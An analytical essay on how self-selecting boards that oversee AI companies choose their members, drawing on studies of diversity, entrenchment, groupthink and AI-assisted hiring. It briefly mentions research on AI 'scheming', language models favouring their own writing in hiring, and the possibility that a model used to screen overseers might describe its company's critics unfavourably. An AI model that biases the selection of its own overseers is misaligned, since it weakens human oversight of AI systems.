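Meta keeps some influence over the arrangement. The current trust agreement (Oversight Board, 2026) lists actions that need the consent of the settlor, the company that created the trust. Meta also decides how much money to add when the original sum runs low. A Board that wanted to survive would have reason to consider this when choosing new members, even if nobody at Meta mentioned a candidate.

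The Board's decisions are also narrow. Meta's platforms have committed to follow its rulings on individual posts (Oversight Board, 2023), but its broader recommendations are only advice. In 2020 a group of academics and campaigners formed the "Real Facebook Oversight Board" in protest, partly because they thought the official one had too little power. If they were right, Meta risked little by letting the official board's members choose one another, because the choice made little difference.

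| | Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation's board | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main power | Elects most of the company's directors | Appoints all of the company's directors | Decides whether individual posts stay online |
| Who chose the first members | Anthropic's board | OpenAI's founders | Facebook chose the co-chairs, then chose the rest with them |
| Who chooses new members | Trustees | Directors | A committee of members, with formal appointment by trustees |
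| The company's say | Trustees must consult its directors and chief executive | Its chief executive has had a seat | It may suggest candidates and keeps some powers over the trust |
| Published about candidates | Biographies of those appointed | Biographies of those appointed | Biographies of those appointed |

In each case, people at the overseen organisation chose at least the first few members. They may have had no better option, since a body cannot choose its own members before it exists. So even a body that is now free to choose its own members began with people the organisation found acceptable. Shah is the only one of the Trust's first members still in office, and he has been there for all four later appointments.

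## What to expect of an AI oversight group that chooses its successors

Anthropic's trustees have chosen only four of their own successors, too few to establish a pattern, but older bodies give some idea of what to expect. If five people have lasting authority over a very capable AI system, including the power to block its release, and fill their own vacancies, they will probably tend to choose people who share their outlook and contacts. The argument for this has four premises: good overseers are hard to identify in advance, members must trust one another, the qualified people are few and mostly connected, and control of the group is valuable for a long time.

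### Uncertainty, trust and control

Hardly anyone has a record of restraining a powerful AI system, and an overseer who prevents a disaster may leave no evidence that one was coming. Kanter thought that managers favour people like themselves when they cannot measure performance, and Gorman found that women's chances of promotion in law firms were worse where the work was more uncertain. Both ideas should apply fairly well to an oversight group, since oversight is at least as hard to measure as management or legal work. However, candidates are usually senior, so members can examine decades of their work in other posts.

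Members would also share trade secrets and knowledge of security weaknesses, so they would need to trust one another, which people tend to find easier with someone they know. Alex Altair, an AI safety researcher who had recently vetted applicants for his own team, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that taking on an acquaintance is "just so much easier". But members can trust people unlike them. American company boards were more willing to appoint a woman, or someone with a skill they lacked, if a director had worked with the candidate before. The need for trust therefore suggests that members will choose people they know, who may or may not resemble them.

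Control would be valuable because a majority of three could decide whether a system worth billions of dollars goes on sale. In Moisson and Tirole's model, patient members guard a thin majority more closely because they expect to benefit from control for longer. Nobody has directly tested that prediction, so this premise has the weakest support. The premise also requires lasting sides within the group. If members agree about everything, they have no majority to protect, and if alliances keep shifting, members cannot tell which candidate would help them keep control. The most likely lasting division is over how much risk to accept for the sake of progress, because that question would return with every major release.

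### The likely pool of candidates

The obvious place to look for overseers is the AI safety field, which tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that organisations in the field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff in September 2025, up from 400 in 2022. Commenters objected that the estimate misses many people who work on safety elsewhere, especially in universities. But only a fraction of the field would have the seniority to oversee a large company. About 110 of the staff counted worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, and would have to resign before they could independently oversee their employer.

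Many people in the field know one another. Transformer describes researchers who share funders, offices, friends and partners, mostly around London and San Francisco. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is also Transformer's main funder, had given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how the community develops and spreads its ideas through web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues found that the community relied heavily on trust and reputation, and saw a risk that its members would all come to think alike.

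The field's leaders still disagree about how dangerous AI is. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports the answers of 59 people who attended a private summit in 2026. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, but answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Attendees broadly agreed that a shortage of talent was holding the field back more than a shortage of money. One commenter complained that the organisers had chosen people partly for their beliefs, and guessed that those invited represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. Another listed camps outside the summit's main circle, including academic machine learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development.

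AI researchers in general have other priorities. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 researchers from mid-2024. Only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI, and 87% thought that AI's benefits at least balanced its risks. The 3% is not directly comparable with the safety leaders' 25%, because someone could think extinction fairly likely and still worry more about misuse. Fewer than 8% of invited researchers took part, and opinions may have changed since 2024. Still, a group that recruited only from safety organisations would draw on an unusual part of the profession.

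An all-male group would be weak evidence of bias. Of the researchers who responded to the survey, 81% were men, and five people chosen from such a pool without regard to sex would all be men about 35% of the time.

Researchers who study AI's dangers are divided between AI safety and AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as biased decisions. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 conference papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, compared with about 51% if researchers had paired up at random. More than 85% of the links between the fields came from 5% of the papers. But about half of the researchers with at least two papers had written something that touched on both subjects, so the pool includes many people who could connect the two fields.

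Anthropic's trustees have mostly looked outside AI safety for new members. A group that wants members with good judgement about institutions has far more candidates than one that insists on expertise in AI safety. The size of the pool of candidates therefore depends partly on the current members, because they decide what counts as a qualification.

### Predictions that could be checked

The following predictions are inferences from other kinds of body, since no AI oversight group has made enough appointments to test them.

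Members of the group would probably resemble one another more in outlook and contacts than in sex or race, because outsiders can see members' sex and race more easily than their opinions. Elite firms and chief executives have similarly recruited people who looked different while still selecting for shared culture or contacts.

Researchers could check this by recording each appointee's past employers, funders, co-authors and published views on AI risk, then comparing the appointees with people of similar standing whom the group might have chosen. If the appointees had no more in common with the group's members than those people did, the prediction would be wrong. Anthropic's record so far fits the prediction only partly, since the trustees chose people from varied professions but all four were men.

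Entrenchment should be more common where members serve longer or where control is contested. A majority of one would probably reject strong candidates from the other side more often than a majority with votes to spare. This would be hard to observe in a group of five, which might make only ten appointments in a decade and keep its votes secret. The length of vacancies may be better evidence. When one of the five seats is empty, the other four members can split evenly. A struggle for control may then leave the seat empty, as disagreement did in India's collegium, instead of producing a weak appointment.

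If members have to consult the company they oversee, their successors are likely to hold views closer to the company's. Members who want a good working relationship may drop a candidate whom the executives dislike, even if the executives have no veto. Suppose each new member's views lie a fifth of the way from the group's average to the company's, and each replaces a member with average views. One appointment to a group of five then closes 4% of the gap, and 17 appointments close half of it without any single choice looking suspicious.

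Researchers could test for this drift by checking whether groups that consult the company less often appoint people who have criticised it than groups that do not consult it. The prediction could fail if a company wanted critics in the group because their presence would reassure regulators or customers.

### Diversity and average performance

Even if all these predictions are right, similarity among members might do little harm. *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) combined 2,638 estimates from 615 reports. The table gives the average correlation between each kind of diversity and team performance, with the range in which about 80% of true effects should fall.

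| Kind of diversity | Average correlation | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic, such as sex, age and nationality | 0.014 | −0.18 to 0.21 |
| Cognitive, such as education, personality and values | 0.020 | −0.17 to 0.21 |
| Job-related, such as role and length of service | 0.042 | −0.15 to 0.23 |
| All kinds | 0.024 | −0.17 to 0.22 |

These averages are tiny. With a correlation of 0.024, someone who always bet on the more diverse of two teams would win about 50.8% of the time. Even at the top of the range for all kinds of diversity, they would win only about 57% of the time.

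Correlations were somewhat more positive for complex or creative work, which should include overseeing AI. Nearly half of the studies concerned management teams, which resemble an oversight group more than most teams do. However, the studies mostly measured cognitive diversity by members' level of education or type of degree, so they provide little evidence about whether a group benefits from members who disagree about the dangers of AI.

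Most of this evidence is correlational, but Wallrich and colleagues also describe a field experiment, published by Hoogendoorn and colleagues in 2017, in which student teams started real companies. Teams with more varied cognitive abilities did better, whatever their average ability. This is stronger evidence of cause and effect, but it concerns differences in ability, and people of very different abilities can share an outlook.

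Diversity may also have drawbacks. In a 2021 meta-analysis that Wallrich and colleagues summarise, differences in personality, values and culture had almost no correlation with performance (−0.01) but were associated with more conflict (0.14). Traylor, Dinh and colleagues combined 406 estimates covering 38,304 teams and found that members of demographically diverse teams were more likely to divide one another into "us" and "them". Yuan, Yin and Sun found that teams with more conflict tended to perform worse, even when the conflict was about the work itself, though results for that kind of conflict varied widely. This may be partly because teams that are doing badly start to argue.

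### Shared blind spots

The average performance of a group's members is a poor guide to how well the group will catch rare disasters, because competent members may all miss the same thing. Suppose each of five overseers misses 20% of serious dangers. If their misses are independent, about 0.03% of dangers will get past all five. Now suppose their shared training makes them all miss the same 10% of dangers, and each independently misses about 11% of the rest. Each overseer still misses 20% overall, but 10% of dangers now get past all five, more than 300 times as many.

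Differences in outlook are most valuable when one worried member can make the group look further. If the group instead acts only when a majority sees the danger, it will miss about 6% of dangers in the first case and 11% in the second.

The International Monetary Fund, for example, is supposed to warn of threats to the financial system, but it failed to foresee the crisis of 2008. In 2011 its Independent Evaluation Office attributed the failure to groupthink, intellectual capture and an insular culture, among other causes. VoxEU's *IMF's psychodrama* notes that the Fund's economists had similar backgrounds and were unreceptive to contrary views. Their many nationalities did not prevent the problem. But the evaluators wrote with hindsight, and many people outside the Fund also missed the crisis, so economists with more varied backgrounds might have missed it too.

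Researchers disagree about how far a shared outlook distorts experts' conclusions. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) examined 158 researchers in 71 teams who had all used the same data to study a question about the effects of immigration, and reported that the researchers' views on immigration influenced their findings. *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (Auspurg and Brüderl, 2026) argues that this result depended on a coding error that excluded 80 data points from four teams, and that correcting the error left the result statistically insignificant. *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) rejects this criticism. While the dispute continues, the study is weak support for the idea that like-minded overseers will make the same mistakes.

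Like-minded overseers could also be too quick to see danger. Transformer quotes researchers who warn that studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, could repeat the mistakes of earlier research on language in apes. Most of the papers they criticise came from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon. Overseers chosen from this set might raise false alarms, whereas a group of technology executives might dismiss warnings that are justified.

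### The case for continuity

Defenders of self-selection could reply that they want new members to resemble the old ones in some ways. A group founded to put safety before profit fails if later members care less about safety. Selection by outsiders gives the company, its investors or a government a chance to install friendly members, and they could spend far more on winning a seat than anyone acting for the public. If the group's authority is lasting, they might need to win control only once. Under self-selection, they would first have to win over the existing members.

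This is a good reason to require commitment to the group's purpose, but it does not justify choosing friends of current members. Members may find it hard to separate the two, because they are better at judging the commitment of people they know. Self-selection also preserves whatever purpose the current members have, which may differ from the founders'. In English towns before 1835, self-selection kept Tories in power in Leicester and Whigs in Nottingham. If consultation slowly brings an oversight group closer to the company, self-selection will preserve that change too.

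AI could make a group's purpose last much longer. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do intellectual work at least as well as people, would make it technically possible to preserve detailed values, and to run institutions that pursue them, for millions of years or more. In the past, institutions have changed because of foreign intervention, the deaths of their leaders, and new technologies or social conditions that favoured other values. AI could weaken several of these causes, since a digital system does not age and can check its stored instructions for errors.

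An oversight group might use such a system to test whether candidates agree with its founders. Members would still die or retire, but their successors would bring fewer new ideas. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that AGI-enforced institutions and a global concentration of power could have extremely long-lasting effects, and that both are fairly likely within our lifetimes. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* gives a more than one-in-three chance that AI progress will begin to accelerate explosively within ten years. If it does, new ways of preserving power could arrive in quick succession.

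Finnveden and colleagues distinguish whether such stability is possible from whether it would be good. Stability would preserve a mistaken founding purpose for as long as a wise one, and nobody can be sure in advance which kind a group has. The organisations that existing groups oversee also helped choose at least the groups' first members, which is a reason to leave outsiders some way to correct a bad start.

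### AI that helps to choose its overseers

Members might also use AI to search for candidates, summarise their careers or rank applications. Studies of hiring suggest this could introduce a different bias. Laurito and colleagues (2025) found that language models rated text written by language models above text written by people.

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several models rewrite 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was common. Most of the models favoured their own versions over the human ones, even after adjustment for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. Models' preference for their own text over other models' was less consistent. Telling a model to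 ignore who wrote a résumé, or combining its evaluations with those of smaller models, reduced its bias against human writing by 17% to 63%.

The bias seems to be smaller when a model has more information. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) had 11 models write cover letters for 500 candidates, and nine of those models score the applications from 1 to 10. When the evaluators saw only the letter, the average gap between the most and least favoured writers was about one point. When they also saw the candidate's CV, the most favoured writer scored only 0.12 points above average, and no evaluator favoured its own letters by more than 0.22 points, while strong candidates' CVs scored 2.25 points higher than moderate candidates' CVs. Even so, in the worst combination of models, about 8% of strong candidates lost to weaker ones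 because of which model wrote their letters.

This bias should matter little when members choose a well-known person after months of discussion. It could matter more if a model first reduced hundreds of applications to a shortlist. A greater danger is that members might rely on the system they oversee, or another from the same company. Such a system might describe the company's critics unfavourably, though neither study tested for this.

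### Matching remedies to the predicted failures

Different failures need different remedies, and each remedy has its own difficulty.

| Predicted failure | Possible remedy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Members choose from their own network | A nominating committee with instructions to search outside it | Members can still reject the people it finds |
| A thin majority protects its control | A single fixed term for each member | The group loses experienced members |
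| A split leaves a seat empty | An outside body fills any seat left empty for six months | One side may stall if it expects to like the outside choice |
| Members drift towards the company | No consultation about candidates, and a ban on later jobs at the company | Some good candidates may refuse to serve |
| Members share a blind spot | Any one member can order an outside investigation | Needless investigations cause delay |
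| AI screening favours some writing | Several models from other companies, with full CVs | Models often favour the same style |

Limiting members to a single term would make control of the group less valuable, because they would have less time to benefit from it. It would also prevent colleagues from removing a dissenter by declining to renew their term, as they can when terms last one year. The term would have to be long enough for members to learn the job, perhaps six years. But members who cannot stay may start looking for their next job, so a single term works better with a ban on later employment at the company.

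Outside bodies could also appoint some members from the start, which would bring in people the existing members do not know and make it harder for one faction to control every seat. In Moisson and Tirole's model, however, reserving too few seats can make recruitment worse. They prefer rewarding the group for good appointments, but that would be difficult here because good overseers are hard to identify.

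If the group published the backgrounds of everyone on its shortlist, without names, it would help outsiders check whether members favour their own network. India's courts publish this information only for the candidates they approve. In a very small field, readers might guess who the unsuccessful candidates were, so the group could publish combined figures for several years of appointments.
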